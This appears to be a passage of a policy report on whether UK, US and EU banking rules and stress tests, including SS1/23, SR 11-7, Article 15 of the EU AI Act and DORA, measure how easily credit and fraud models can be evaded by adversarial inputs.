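The first is an analysis of how investment in AI and its adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. One concern is a sharp fall in the value of AI companies after they have borrowed heavily. The results will inform the Bank's wider stress tests, including those that cover the whole financial system. They could show how much a bank would lose in such a crash, but they would not show whether its credit model can resist evasion, because the model would receive accurate information.

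Breeden also said that the Bank is working to include AI in tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and operational failures. An industry group that the Bank helps to chair has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. This work comes closest to evasion because it includes an intelligent opponent. Intruders who stole a copy of a fraud model, for example, could plan a white-box attack on it. But the exercises, as Breeden describes them, do not measure how many frauds the model would then miss.

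The third project simulates AI agents that trade in financial markets, to find out when they might all buy or sell together. Such herding could turn a fall in prices into a crash. It can happen without manipulation if many agents have learned similar strategies from similar data. A manipulator might also trigger it with fake orders, but the Bank's stated aim is to study the agents' collective behaviour.

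None of the three, as described, measures the evasion of a credit or fraud model. To measure it, a supervisor would have to ask a bank to alter its own past applications or payments and report how many bad ones the model approved before and after the changes.

The replies from the Treasury and the FCA, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises them, also do not address evasion tests. The Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. The FCA emphasised its support for firms that want to experiment, and said it was looking for ways to help protect the country against cyberattacks that use AI.

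The Bank's Financial Stability Report of July 2026 gave more prominence to the risk that advanced AI will make cyberattacks faster and cheaper, according to UK Finance (2026), a trade association for banks. The Bank also confirmed that it would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, and it plans to add advanced AI to the 2027 cyber test. Better cybersecurity makes it harder to steal a model or a customer's account, but it does not stop an applicant from overstating income on an ordinary form.

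### What the rules require

#### Model-risk guidance

Banking supervisors deal with faulty models mainly through guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The main UK guidance is SS1/23, a set of principles that the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued in 2023. Breeden says that the principles are neutral about technology but were written with AI in mind, and that the Bank intends to build on them in 2026.

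In October 2025, the PRA discussed how to apply them to AI with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms. Breeden's list of topics includes explaining a model's decisions, overfitting, independent validation and monitoring a model in use, but not evasion. However, an independent validator required to look for a model's weaknesses could reasonably run an adversarial stress test, and monitoring might reveal that stated incomes have started to cluster just above a threshold.

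US practice grew out of SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under its original text, banks should check that a model is stable over a range of inputs, find the conditions in which it becomes unreliable, and have competent people outside the development team challenge it. An evasion test fits all three expectations, although the text predates most research on adversarial attacks and does not mention them. A bank that varies one input at a time could satisfy the wording and still miss a combination of small changes that gets bad loans approved.

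#### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The requirement covers prevention, detection and response, so adversarial training, a separate detector and human review could all contribute. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not specify which attack to test with, so two lenders could both claim to comply after tests of very different strength.

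The duty covers only some financial models. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

| Model | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for an individual | Yes |
| Credit score for a company | No |
| Detection of card fraud | No, expressly excepted |
| Trading in shares | No |

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems reflects the harm that a system might do to people's rights, and being refused a loan can be serious. The list is a poor guide to where evasion is most likely. People try to defeat fraud detectors every day, yet these systems fall outside Article 15 unless another part of the Act brings them in.

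Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders should therefore take the deadline from the current consolidated text.

#### Threat-led testing

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, authorities select larger or more important firms, which must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers study the methods of real attackers and use them against the firm's live systems, including those that support its critical functions.

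This resembles an adaptive attack, because the testers can change their approach when a defence stops them. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Such a test could include a fraud model if an important service depends on it. Testers usually aim, though, to break into a system, take control of it or steal data. Someone who sends well-chosen payments through the ordinary channel does none of these, so a bank could do well in a penetration test while its fraud model remained easy to evade.
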